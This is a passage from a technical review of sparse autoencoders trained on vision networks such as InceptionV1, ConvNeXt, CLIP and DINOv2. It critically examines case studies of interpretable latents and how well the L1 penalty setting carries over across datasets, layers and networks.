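Of these results, the rescaling rules for λ are the most general. They hold for any dictionary, whether or not its atoms overlap, because they only compare one loss with another. But they describe the minimum of the loss, not the path toward it. If activations grow by a factor of 10, the SAE's biases must too, and Adam changes parameters by steps that hardly depend on the scale of the loss. With the same learning rate, the biases therefore take longer to reach their new values. Anthropic's recipe also caps the size of each gradient at a fixed value, which affects large and small activations differently. Normalising the data is therefore safer than rescaling λ by hand.

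The soft threshold applies only when atoms are perpendicular. If two active atoms have a cosine similarity of ρ, and both remain active, minimising the loss over both latents lowers each by λ/(2(1 + ρ)) instead of λ/2. With λ = 1, each latent shrinks by 0.33 when ρ = 0.5 and by 1 when ρ = −0.5. Shrinkage in an overcomplete dictionary therefore depends on which other latents are active, so adding the same constant to every active latent would overcorrect some and undercorrect others.

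Overlap can also make the simple encoder turn on a latent whose concept is absent. Suppose latent i uses its own atom as encoder weights and −λ/2 as its bias, and another concept with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to that atom is present at strength 6. Even if concept i is absent, the weighted sum is 0.6, so at λ = 1 the latent exceeds its threshold of 0.5 and activates at 0.1. At strength 4 the sum would be 0.4, and the latent would stay off. The threshold filters out interference as well as weak concepts, and a smaller λ lets more of both through. A one-layer encoder cannot in general correct for this interference exactly, as the section on theory and synthetic tests explains. The merging and absorption calculations avoid the problem by assuming perpendicular features with fixed strengths.

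Wright and Sharkey's multipliers can be used to check the formula on a trained SAE. If every latent loses the same constant, weak latents should need larger multipliers than strong ones, and how often a latent is active should make no difference. Weak latents did need larger multipliers, with a correlation of −0.71 between the logarithm of a latent's strength and its multiplier. When they measured the correction as an added amount instead, its correlation with strength nearly vanished, as it should if the loss is constant. Contrary to the formula, however, frequently active latents needed larger corrections, with a correlation of 0.79 for the multipliers. The post describes another effect that depends on frequency, in which interference adds noise to the encoder's input and so lowers the values it learns. That effect does not account for the corrections either, because the encoder was frozen,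 so the link with frequency remains unexplained.

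## Case studies of single image models

InceptionV1 was a good network for testing SAEs because researchers had already described many of its neurons by hand. Their project, Circuits, tried to reverse-engineer the network one neuron at a time, and polysemantic neurons were its main obstacle. In 2024 Gorton trained SAEs on the five early layers that the project had catalogued, and could compare the latents with the neurons described there.

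### Training on InceptionV1

Gorton's sample, ten grid positions per ImageNet picture with a preference for large activations, comes to about 12 million vectors. The settings varied by layer:

| Layer | λ | Expansion factor | Neurons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | Whole layer |
| conv2d1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | Whole layer |
| conv2d2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 | Whole layer |
| mixed3a | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 3×3 branch |
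| mixed3b | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 5×5 branch |

The penalty at conv2d1 is 50 times the penalty at conv2d0. Part of the difference may be due to the size of the activations, since λ has to grow with it, and part may be a decision to make the code sparser. The paper gives no activation sizes and no reason for the values, so a reader can't separate the two. It also reports no R², L0 or count of dead latents, so although the settings in the table produced some good latents, a reader can't tell whether they worked equally well in all five layers.

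The PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 that Gorton started from had small errors in one normalisation step that significantly changed the model's behaviour. Gorton fixed them first, since the SAEs would otherwise have been trained on a different network from the one in the Circuits papers.

### The missing curve detectors

Curve detectors are probably the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues note in *Curve Detectors* (2020) that these neurons emerged even though training rewarded only correct labels. The researchers recorded how strongly each neuron responded to synthetic images of curves with different orientations and radii. They expressed the responses in standard deviations, which shows how unusual a strong response is.

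Gorton ran the same test on latents from mixed3b. Some closely matched known curve neurons. Others, the missing curve detectors of the paper's title, filled several gaps in the known family by responding most strongly to orientations that no neuron covered.

The test on synthetic images is the best evidence in the study, because those images vary only the curve, whereas in photographs a curve of a given orientation comes with particular objects and textures. The test is limited because orientation is continuous. A larger dictionary might divide the same range among more latents, so the number of new detectors may depend on the SAE as much as on InceptionV1. The section on theory and synthetic tests discusses such continuous families further.

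The Circuits project had also found "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton looked at one of them, neuron 359 in mixed3b, and found that three latents accounted for most of it. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, and the third was another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with higher λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell, and those of the two single-curve latents rose.

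A stronger penalty lowers activations if nothing else changes, so shrinkage can't explain the rise in the single-curve latents. The result fits the merging argument from the previous section, since two very different curves probably don't often appear in the same small region of a picture. The separation also suggests that superposition at least partly explains why this neuron was polysemantic, because the rest of the branch must have responded differently to the two curves. However, the evidence comes from only one neuron and three SAEs, and a latent's maximum activation depends on a single extreme patch.

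Gorton found the other examples by inspecting images at different activation levels. In conv2d1, one latent responds fairly cleanly to brightness gradients. The Circuits researchers had been unable to categorise neuron 44, which contributes most to this latent. The SAE divided that neuron's activity among latents for brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters, which are striped patterns at a particular angle and scale. In mixed3b, the SAE split a neuron that responds most to boundaries with fur on one side into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation.

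The fur example is harder to interpret than the double curve. The SAE may have separated two features that the network represents separately. But the L1 penalty favors latents for combinations of features, so one would also expect it to produce one latent for boundaries and another for furry boundaries. Inspecting the two latents can't show which explanation is right.

Gorton calls the paper a very early report and says its examples seem representative of a general trend, but acknowledges not trying to defend this claim systematically.

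### Features spread across branches

From mixed3a onwards, each layer of InceptionV1 runs filters of several sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs into one long vector. *Branch Specialization* (2021), another article from the Circuits project, examines whether neural networks have larger structures comparable to the organs of a body. It reports that curve detectors are concentrated in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b.

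Gorton relied on this idea to save computing time, training only on the 3×3 branch of mixed3a and the 5×5 branch of mixed3b. Gorton expected a network with so little space to put each feature in the branch whose filter size suits it best, but an appendix added later shows that this was too optimistic. For the appendix, Gorton trained a new SAE on all branches of mixed3b together and measured how much of each latent's positive weight fell on neurons in the 5×5 branch. This share was about 80% for the most specialised latents and almost zero for others, and many latents seemed to be spread across branches. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the main result still holds, but an SAE trained on one branch will miss features that several branches store jointly.

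*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) trains sparse autoencoders on five entire layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, where superposition seemed to be widespread. It drops the L1 penalty because of dead latents. Bozoukov cites an Anthropic language-model SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and argues that so many dead latents would make specialisation hard to find.

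The replacement is a TopK rule with 32 active latents per vector, which a later section compares with L1. Bozoukov also made the encoder the transpose of the decoder, again to prevent dead latents. All five layers used the same k and expansion factor of 16, so Bozoukov didn't have to choose a penalty for each layer. But the study gives no count of dead latents and includes no L1 SAE trained on the same layers, so the case for replacing L1 with TopK rests on results from language models.

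Bozoukov's training data also differed from Gorton's. Bozoukov used only the ten positions with the largest activations in each image and trained each SAE on about a billion vectors.

In mixed4a, the latents concentrated in the 5×5 branches responded to complex geometric shapes, as the *Branch Specialization* research had suggested. In mixed4b, they responded to animals in a particular position or pose, such as facing left or standing on the right side of the picture. Mixed4c had a mixture of pose latents and general animal latents, and those in mixed4d and mixed4e seemed specific to species. Colour latents in mixed4d tended to draw on a 1×1 branch instead, which makes sense because a 1×1 filter can combine channels but can't compare neighbouring positions.

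Bozoukov also traced a path through three layers by removing the activation vector most related to a latent, finding the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matching it to a latent by cosine similarity. Two latents in mixed4b, for animals facing left and right, led to an animal latent in mixed4c, which led to latents for white fluffy fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The paper describes the mixed4c latent as a detector of animal faces in one place and of animals near the bottom of the picture in another, which shows how imprecise a label based on a handful of images can be.

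The same latent had about 40% of its norm on 5×5 neurons, which Bozoukov takes as a sign of specialisation. In mixed4c, 64 of the 512 neurons are in the 5×5 branch. If the norm is the ordinary length of a vector, a latent with equal weight on every neuron would have √(64/512), or 35%, of its norm there, so 40% is weak evidence of specialisation. The animal-part latents in mixed4d, mostly between 40% and 60%, are more convincing, and the 80% that Gorton found in mixed3b is well above what equal weights would give.

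### Aircraft parts or aircraft families

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to the L1 penalty to study a much more specialised classifier. Sharma took ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it to recognise 70 families of aircraft, such as the Boeing 747 and the Dash 8. It classified 92.2% of the test images correctly.

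The SAE was trained on activations from the final stage of the network, just before the network averages its 7 by 7 grid into one vector. Each grid position has 768 numbers, and the SAE has 8,192 latents, an expansion factor of about 10.7. The dataset has 10,000 pictures, 80% of them for training, which gives about 392,000 distinct training vectors, or 48 per latent. Gorton's InceptionV1 sample had about 12 million vectors.

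Sharma set λ to 0.01. This is larger than Gorton's values but not directly comparable with them, because both terms of Sharma's loss are averages. It corresponds to a λ of about 0.0009 when both terms are sums, by the conversion in the previous section. For atoms of length 1, the penalty removes only activations below about 0.0005, while strong activations in this SAE are well above 1. Sharma also describes no limit on the length of the atoms, so training could have weakened the penalty further by lengthening them.

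Because the penalty is so weak, the SAE's R² of 0.9978 is less impressive than it sounds. An autoencoder could copy all 768 numbers exactly with 1,536 latents, using one for each number's positive values and another for its negative values, and Sharma's SAE has more than five times that many. Such a copy would be useless for interpretation. Only L0 could show whether the SAE found a sparse description, and the paper doesn't report it.

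To find latents worth naming, Sharma ranked each latent by its average activation on the 50 test patches that activated it most, inspected the top 100 latents, and chose eight that were interpretable and different from one another.

| Latent | What the strongest patches show | Most common family in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1420 | Flap track fairings (covers under the wing), also parts of the fuselage | A330, 36% |
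| 1589 | Cockpits of old warplanes, sometimes the nose | DHC-1, 78% |
| 2545 | Rear landing gear, also engines | Boeing 737, 100% |
| 2817 | Rear landing gear struts, also fuselage and areas near the engine | Dash 8, 100% |
| 3807 | Fuselage windows on business jets | Gulfstream, 90% |
| 3822 | Struts between the wings of biplanes | DH-82, 98% |
| 3892 | Areas near the wing and engine | Boeing 747, 100% |
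| 6392 | Fuselage windows on airliners | Boeing 737, 78% |

Sharma warns that these labels are approximate and that none of the eight latents responds cleanly to a single part. The last column also shows that the top patches for latent 2545 come only from Boeing 737s, although many aircraft have rear landing gear. It could be a landing-gear latent that happens to activate most strongly on 737s, or a "Boeing 737" latent that activates most strongly where the evidence for a 737 is clearest. The second reading is quite plausible because this layer's output goes almost directly to the scores for each family.

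The 50 strongest patches aren't enough to distinguish these readings. Sampling lower activation levels, as Gorton did, might have helped. If the latent also responds weakly to landing gear on other aircraft, that would support the part label. The patches are also less independent than their number suggests. The test set averages about 14 pictures per family, so 50 patches from one family will often include several from the same photograph.

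To test whether the latents matter to the classifier, Sharma blurred the patch where a latent was most active and compared the result with blurring a random patch elsewhere in the picture. The score for the correct family dropped by 0.48 for the chosen patch and 0.08 for the random one. Blurring the 3 by 3 block around the chosen patch lowered the score by 4.5 and changed the predicted family in 22% of cases, compared with 1.1 and 4.5% for a random block.

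The classifier clearly uses evidence in these patches. But the random patches could fall on sky or runway, while a patch that strongly activates an aircraft latent is almost certainly on the aircraft. A fairer comparison would have used random patches from other parts of the same aircraft. Without it, the experiment can't show that the latent picks out a particularly important part of the aircraft.

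The second experiment set the latent to zero without changing the image. This lowered the correct class's score by 0.007 when done only at the most active position and by 0.098 when done at all 49 positions. No prediction changed. The largest drop was 0.24, for the Boeing 747 latent. Sharma measured these drops relative to the SAE's ordinary reconstruction, which keeps reconstruction error out of the comparison. Setting a random latent to zero had almost no effect, but this is a weak control if most latents are inactive on a given patch.

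Averaging partly explains the local result. The network averages the 49 positions right after this layer, so a change at one position reaches the classifier at one forty-ninth of its strength. Averaging can't explain why removing a latent everywhere also has a small effect. Sharma's explanation is that the classifier combines evidence from many features and places, and that removing one latent underestimates the importance of the concept behind it. The weak penalty may also be a cause. If it allowed the SAE to spread one concept across dozens of latents, removing any one of them would do little, even if the classifier relied heavily on the concept. Removing groups of related latents, which Sharma proposes as future work, would better measure a concept's importance. Training again with a larger λ would test whether the weak penalty contributes to the small effect.

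### Dog breeds in CLIP

In 2024 Hugo Fry trained an L1 SAE on CLIP activations. *Package saev*, the documentation for OSU NLP Group's SAE toolkit, describes this as the first public work to train an SAE on a vision transformer and reports that Fry used the network's 22nd layer. Fry used only the class token, so ImageNet supplied little more than a million vectors. The SAE had 65,536 latents, an expansion factor of 64, and a λ of 8 × 10⁻⁵. On average, 26 latents were active per image, and R² was 0.86.

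The CLIP latents were much more abstract than curves or landing gear, and included ones for the First World War, the 1950s, Italy, taxidermy, and animals eating other animals. The images that most strongly activated the Italy latent included a photograph of a dog with a watermark ending in ".it", and a Doctor Who latent responded to a penguin in a long striped scarf. CLIP was trained on captions, which would mention such things, whereas representing them would do little to help a classifier predict ImageNet's labels.

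Fry checked a few of these latents with feature visualisation. The synthetic image for a tennis latent contained rackets, balls, a wristband and the letters "ATP", the initials of the men's professional tour. This rules out some accidental explanations, such as the latent responding only to green courts.

Unlike these examples, the great majority of the dictionary's latents belonged to a cluster that was very rarely active and responded to unrelated images, although no latent was dead on a test of 524,288 pictures. The encoder directions in the cluster were nearly identical, so thousands of latents were near-copies of a single one. A smaller SAE, with an expansion factor of 16, had the same cluster. Its average L0 was also about 26, yet Fry found one picture that activated 6,458 of its 16,384 latents. Such pictures can go unnoticed when only the average L0 and the number of dead latents are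 reported.

Fry attributed the cluster to ImageNet's lack of variety. CLIP was trained on a far larger set of images, and a fairly small number of directions may be enough to describe what it does on ImageNet. Of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, 118 are for dogs, so a general dog latent would be active on more than a tenth of the images.

The images that most strongly activated the dog latents showed many breeds, whereas those for latents on other subjects tended to have fewer labels. Fry concluded that the SAE has difficulty separating breeds. CLIP may be partly responsible, because if it represents two terrier breeds almost identically, the SAE has little difference to learn. The L1 penalty could add to the problem, because it removes weak directions first, and the difference between two breeds is probably weak compared with the features that all dogs share. Comparing how well a simple classifier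 can tell the breeds apart from CLIP's activations and from the latents would show how much the SAE loses.

Fry also found that CLIP became slightly better at matching ImageNet pictures with their labels when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, with its loss falling from 1.895 to 1.775. Fry suggests that the reconstruction error happens to push apart classes that CLIP represents as nearly the same, such as similar dog breeds. The SAE, which was trained only on ImageNet, may also discard directions that matter for other pictures but interfere with classifying ImageNet. If so, it could worsen CLIP's performance on a broader collection of images.

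Later work used layer 22 more often than other layers, but *A Suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, which builds on Fry's SAE, found that layer 20 seemed to have the most monosemantic latents. This result may not apply to Fry's setup, because the paper's SAEs cover all 257 tokens of each image instead of only the class token.

### What the examples can establish

The four studies report different things about their SAEs, which makes them hard to compare even on basic measures.

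| Study | Activations | Expansion factor | Sparsity rule | R² | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton | InceptionV1, five early layers | 2 to 8 | L1, λ from 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bozoukov | InceptionV1, mixed4a to mixed4e | 16 | 32 largest latents | Not reported | 32, fixed |
| Sharma | ConvNeXt-Tiny, final stage | 10.7 | L1, λ = 0.01 | 0.998 | Not reported |
| Fry | CLIP, class token at layer 22 | 64 | L1, λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.86 | 26 |

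A single well-tested latent is enough to show that interpretable latents exist in an image model, and the new curve detectors meet that standard. Estimating how common such latents are would require judging every latent in a random sample, which none of these studies reports doing. Sharma chose eight latents, a thousandth of the dictionary, partly because they made sense. Fry's most striking latents come from an SAE in which most latents had no clear meaning.

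The settings are even harder to carry over to another model. The values of λ in the table differ by a factor of up to 100,000, and the studies also differ in network, layer, training data and dictionary size. There is no reason to expect that a λ copied from one of them would give a similar L0 on a new classifier. To find out which of these differences matter, researchers would need to run experiments that change one at a time.

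## Experiments across datasets, layers and networks

Researchers use "transfer" to mean two things. Hyperparameter transfer means training a new SAE on another dataset, layer or network with the λ and other settings that worked on the first. Dictionary transfer means applying a trained SAE, unchanged, to other images or to a modified network. One can work where the other fails, since an SAE trained on ImageNet might reconstruct photographs of flowers well while a new SAE trained on flowers alone with the same λ turns out poor.

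None of the five studies compared here reports a proper test of hyperparameter transfer between image datasets. Such a test requires three SAEs: one with λ tuned on the first dataset, one trained on the second dataset with that same λ, and one with λ tuned on the second dataset. Comparing the last two shows how much worse the reused λ performs. The closest studies hold λ fixed while varying the dataset, layer or network, so they show how much L0 and R² change, but not how much better a retuned SAE would have been.

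### One λ on three datasets

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used λ = 10⁻⁵ for every L1 SAE they trained. Their datasets were CUB-200 (photographs of birds), a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Caltech-101 (pictures of single objects). They took patch vectors from the final layers of three vision transformers: DINOv2, a plain ViT, and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images. Each SAE had 12,288 latents, 32 times the length of DINOv2's vectors and 16 times the length of the others'.

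| Network | R²: birds | R²: ImageNet subset | R²: Caltech | Autointerpretability: birds | Autointerpretability: ImageNet subset | Autointerpretability: Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.971 | 0.925 | 0.951 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| ViT | 0.963 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| SigLIP | 0.990 | 0.978 | 0.974 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The same λ gave nearly the same density in all nine settings, between 49.8% and 50.2%, but the codes weren't sparse on any of the datasets. More than 6,000 of the 12,288 latents were active per patch, while the vectors they describe have only 384 or 768 entries.

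Batch normalisation, which Chiaburu and colleagues added to the encoder, probably explains why the density is about one half in every setting. Before the ReLU, it subtracts each latent's average over the training batch, divides by the standard deviation, and adds a learned shift that normally starts at zero. If the shift stays near zero and the values are roughly symmetric, about half of them are positive and pass the ReLU, so the density is about 50% even without a penalty. A strong enough penalty would push the learned shifts down until most latents were off, so the observed density suggests that λ had almost no effect.

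This is an inference, because Chiaburu and colleagues didn't vary λ. Training one SAE with λ = 0 would test it. If the inference is right, that SAE's density should also be near 50%. Their appendix gives the usual range for λ as 10⁻³ to 10⁻², 100 to 1,000 times the value they used.

The dictionary atoms may have stayed at their random starting positions. Coherence, the largest cosine similarity between two atoms, was 0.3146 for DINOv2 and 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP on all three datasets. If the atoms had adapted to the data, coherence should differ at least slightly between birds and household objects. The reported values are also close to the expected maximum for 12,288 random directions, which is about 0.29 in 384 dimensions and 0.21 in 768. A high R² doesn't rule out random atoms, because an encoder with thousands of active latents can learn to build almost any vector from random directions.

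If λ was inactive, we can't learn from the nine SAEs whether a working λ carries over. But R² depends on the dataset even when the settings and the density stay the same. For DINOv2, the SAE left 2.9% of the variance unexplained on birds and 7.5% on the ImageNet subset. This may be because bird photographs resemble one another more than pictures from 100 classes do, though the datasets also differ in size. An R² of 0.97 on a narrow dataset therefore doesn't imply the same R² on a broad one.

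### Whether the measures agree

Chiaburu and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether the usual SAE measures track interpretability, so they adapted the autointerpretability score to images. They divided each picture into a 4 by 4 grid and had a captioning model describe every square. They gave the language model Gemma these captions instead of the pictures, using the captions for five pictures to explain a latent and those for ten others to test the explanation. Shuffling the captions brought the score to about zero, so the score depends on what the squares contain. A latent can also score low because the captions leave out what it detects.

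In each of the nine settings they also trained a TopK SAE and an SAE that uses matching pursuit. Matching pursuit chooses atoms one at a time, each time taking the atom that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained. The average autointerpretability score was 0.26 for L1, 0.08 for TopK and 0.35 for matching pursuit.

The three methods can't be ranked by these averages, because their densities differed too much (50%, 20% and 0.8%). Even the TopK SAEs kept about 2,450 latents per patch, more than three times the number of entries in the longest vectors, while matching pursuit used at most 100. Matching pursuit may have scored best because its codes were sparse, because it chooses atoms in a better way, or both.

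The same problem affects the correlations. Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures across the 27 SAEs and treated a correlation beyond ±0.6 as high. Only three pairs passed that threshold, all among density, coherence and a score for how far the atoms lie from any real activation vector. Denser SAEs had lower coherence, the opposite of what one would expect under the linear representation hypothesis. But density hardly varied within each type of SAE, so the correlation mostly reflects a difference between types. The L1 dictionaries, which may never have moved from their random initialization, had lower coherence than the trained ones.

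The monosemanticity and autointerpretability scores did not correlate highly with each other or with anything else. The monosemanticity scores were very low, from 0.0004 to 0.106, partly because the formula divides by the number of image pairs. The weighted average described earlier divides by the total weight instead. With the first formula, a latent active on only ten pictures of the same bird scores close to zero, because nearly all pairs in the dataset have a weight of zero. This penalises sparse latents whatever they respond to, and the matching pursuit SAEs did score lowest. The lack of agreement between the two scores is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

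The study also includes a survey of 21 people, 16 of whom gave usable answers. Each worked on two latents, one for tree branches and one for water. They looked at pictures with the latent's values marked, described the concept, and predicted the values on new pictures. On the 14 pictures where a score was possible, people's scores and Gemma's correlated at 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Gemma did better than the average participant on both latents (0.66 against 0.51 for branches, 0.88 against 0.63 for water). Both latents had an obvious subject and came from a matching pursuit SAE, so the survey doesn't show whether the automatic score is reliable for muddled latents or for those of the L1 SAEs.

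On bird photographs, L1 latents from DINOv2 scored 0.30 at layer 2, 0.40 at layer 5, 0.30 at layer 8 and 0.35 at the final layer. The network's own neurons scored 0.30, 0.28, 0.24 and 0.28 at the same layers. The SAE had a modest advantage at every layer except layer 2, where the scores were equal. The neuron averages for the earlier layers are based on few neurons because many had no score. At layer 2, 181 of the 200 selected neurons had no score.

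### One λ across layers and token types

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence on reusing λ. Its SAE, PatchSAE, encodes every image patch as well as the class token. Lim, Choi and colleagues took most of their settings, including λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵ and the expansion factor of 64, from Fry's SAE for the class token of CLIP ViT-L/14. They then moved to the smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 and from the class token to all tokens. In their appendix, they report how L0 changed at each step.

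| Network | Tokens | Layer | L0 at λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Fry's original | Class token | Listed as 11 | 26 |
| ViT-L/14, repeated | Class token | Listed as 11 | 29 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class token | 11 | 25 |
| ViT-B/16 | All | 11 | 149 |
| ViT-B/16 | All | 8 | 182 |
| ViT-B/16 | All | 5 | 299 |
| ViT-B/16 | All | 2 | 243 |

Changing the network made little difference to L0, but including the patches multiplied it by six, and moving from layer 11 to layer 5 then doubled it. The same λ thus produced SAEs with between 25 and 299 active latents per token, even though all of them were trained on ImageNet with networks from the CLIP family. The two networks may not have been compared at exactly the same depth, because ViT-L/14 has 24 layers and other accounts place Fry's SAE at layer 22.

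Lim and colleagues also varied the other settings one at a time on the class token of ViT-L/14, starting from the SAE with 29 active latents. Increasing λ tenfold reduced L0 to 5.6, and setting λ to 0 raised it to 17,571. Halving the expansion factor raised L0 to 36, while doubling it lowered L0 only to 28. Starting the decoder bias at the mean of the data instead of the geometric median raised L0 to 32. Turning off ghost gradients, a training technique that revives dead latents, reduced L0 by about a third, to 19. The same published λ can therefore give a different L0 when settings unrelated to the penalty change.

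Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, give the most detailed layer-by-layer figures. They used CLIP ViT-B/32, ImageNet and SAEs with 49,152 latents, and swept λ over a very wide range. They report results for four values of λ at each of the first six layers. These SAEs reconstruct the output of each layer's MLP, the feed-forward part of a transformer layer.

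| Layer | L0 at λ = 10⁻⁴ | R² at λ = 10⁻⁴ | L0 at λ = 10⁻⁵ | R² at λ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0.89 | 598 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 250 | 0.82 | 1,479 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 294 | 0.82 | 1,939 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 417 | 0.78 | 1,978 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 406 | 0.77 | 1,975 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 368 | 0.77 | 1,841 | 0.98 |

At λ = 10⁻⁴, L0 varies sevenfold between layers. To reach the same L0 of roughly 600, layer 0 needs a λ of 10⁻⁵, layer 1 needs 5 × 10⁻⁵ and layer 3 needs about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The required λ can therefore differ by a factor of about eight between two layers of the same network, on the same dataset.

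At an L0 of roughly 600, the SAEs' R² falls from 0.99 at layer 0 to 0.91 at layer 1 and 0.82 at layer 3. The deeper layers seem to need more directions for the same accuracy, at least with this dictionary size and amount of training.

Changing λ affects patches and the class token very differently. At layer 4, lowering λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ raised the average L0 over all tokens about fivefold, from 406 to 1,975, and raised the class token's L0 almost 70-fold, from 16 to 1,114. This network has 49 patches for every class token, so the average mostly reflects the patches. A λ that gives a sensible average L0 could therefore leave the class token with almost no active latents or far too many.

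L0 also varies across the image. Joseph and colleagues found more active latents on patches near the centre, where photographers usually put the subject, and this held up to the last layer. The class token had few active latents in the early layers and many more from around layer 6 or 7. Patches generally had 300 to 700 active latents, whereas public SAEs for the language model GPT-2 average 20 to 50. They suggest that images and text differ fundamentally in sparsity. That may be true, but L0 depends on λ as much as on the network, and their table includes SAEs with an average L0 of 57 and of nearly 2,000 for the same kind of data. A fair comparison with GPT-2 would match the SAEs on R² or on how much their reconstructions degrade the model's output.

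### The same sweep on three networks

Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on the final class embeddings of DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet. They tried seven values of λ from 0.1 to 100 and expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32. They also tried three sparsity rules: the L1 penalty with a ReLU, TopK with k from 4 to 256, and Gated SAEs, which use separate steps to choose the active latents and to set their values. They trained each SAE for three passes over the ImageNet training set.

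The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the latents to predict ImageNet labels measured how much useful information the latents kept. Accuracy held up over a wide range of λ for DINOv2, but fell for CLIP when the penalty made the code very sparse. The expansion factor and sparsity rule made little difference to accuracy, especially for ResNet.

CLIP's embeddings may need more latents than DINOv2's, or the same λ may have penalised CLIP more heavily. Olson and colleagues report no normalisation, and if CLIP's embeddings have smaller norms, a λ of 50 removes a larger fraction of them. Plotting accuracy against L0 instead of λ for both networks would better distinguish these explanations.

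In a supplementary experiment, the linear classifier received the encoder's output before the ReLU, and even SAEs trained with a strict penalty reached high accuracy. The encoder's weights had therefore kept the information needed to tell the classes apart, and accuracy fell because the ReLU removed it by setting negative values to zero. The soft threshold should behave this way when λ is too large for the data.

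Olson and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 and an expansion factor of 8 for the main comparison. They tested the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on four datasets with the same labels but different kinds of images. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, ImageNet-A has photographs selected because classifiers get them wrong, and ImageNet-R has paintings, cartoons and sculptures.

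| Accuracy in % | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with SAE | 83.8 | 75.5 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with SAE | 81.9 | 72.5 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 68.6 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with SAE | 78.3 | 66.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

On the four shifted collections, the SAE raised accuracy in five of twelve cases and lowered it in seven, although Olson and colleagues describe it as an improvement over the original embeddings on shifted data, except with ResNet. The largest change was a loss of almost nine points for DINOv2 on artistic images. Apart from the sketches, where DINOv2 gained a point, those images look least like the photographs the SAE was trained on.

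The gains probably don't come only from giving the classifier eight times as many inputs, and therefore eight times as many weights. SAEs trained with λ = 0 had the same number of latents, yet gave results similar to the original embeddings. Olson and colleagues add that more tuning of the classifiers might have improved the scores without an SAE.

They also trained an SAE on each of DINOv2's 40 layers and found little latent activity in the early ones, where the class token seems to contain almost no information about the picture. To measure whether latents match broader categories, they used WordNet, the hierarchy of nouns from which ImageNet takes its labels. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. Coverage is the share of ImageNet classes in that category that activate the latent. A latent that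 is active for all whales and nothing else has a coverage of 1.

Of the 491,520 latents across all layers, 479 had a coverage above 0.99. Only six of as many random vectors did, and none of the 61,440 original coordinates. The SAE clearly did better than chance, but 479 is only about 0.1% of the latents. A latent active for just one class automatically gets a coverage of 1, so the more interesting cases are the 90 latents at layer 36 that perfectly covered a category of several classes, such as sharks and rays, woodwind instruments, or warships.

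In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng compare more networks under stricter control. They trained 60 SAEs on ImageNet activations from five vision transformers of the same size, pretrained in four different ways, and estimated how much of the variation in seven measures came from the network and how much from the SAE's settings. The network explained over 90% of the variation in three measures and over 60% in five. The SAE's settings were the main source of variation only for reconstruction error.

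The Masked Autoencoder, a network that learned to fill in hidden parts of images, differed most clearly from the others. None of its SAEs had latents whose activity formed spatial patterns beyond chance, while the other four networks all produced strongly spatial latents. If a researcher tunes λ on one of those four and gets poor results on the Masked Autoencoder, the choice of λ may not be the cause.

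A variance share depends on how widely the experimenters vary each factor, so a broader range of λ could have raised the share due to the settings. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good score on one network as evidence that the SAE's settings are good. Gohil and colleagues also report that reconstruction error and performance on later tasks diverge across networks, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But a negative correlation is expected if lower error and higher performance are both better, so the claim depends on the direction in which they scored the two measures. They also warn that latents with high monosemanticity did not make fine-grained classification more accurate, which is easier to interpret.

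### Using a trained dictionary elsewhere

Evidence on dictionary transfer is more encouraging than evidence on λ, but much of it consists of examples. Lim and colleagues trained PatchSAE only on ImageNet, then looked for the pictures in other datasets that most activated its latents. For a Christmas latent, these pictures showed Christmas objects and decorations. For a hockey and skating latent, they included a picture from a food dataset with a hockey game in the background. In datasets of flowers and pets, the top pictures for this latent were unrelated and activated it only weakly, as they should when a dataset contains little hockey. The strongest examples of a latent on a new dataset can therefore be meaningless, so the analyst has to check their activation values before naming the latent.

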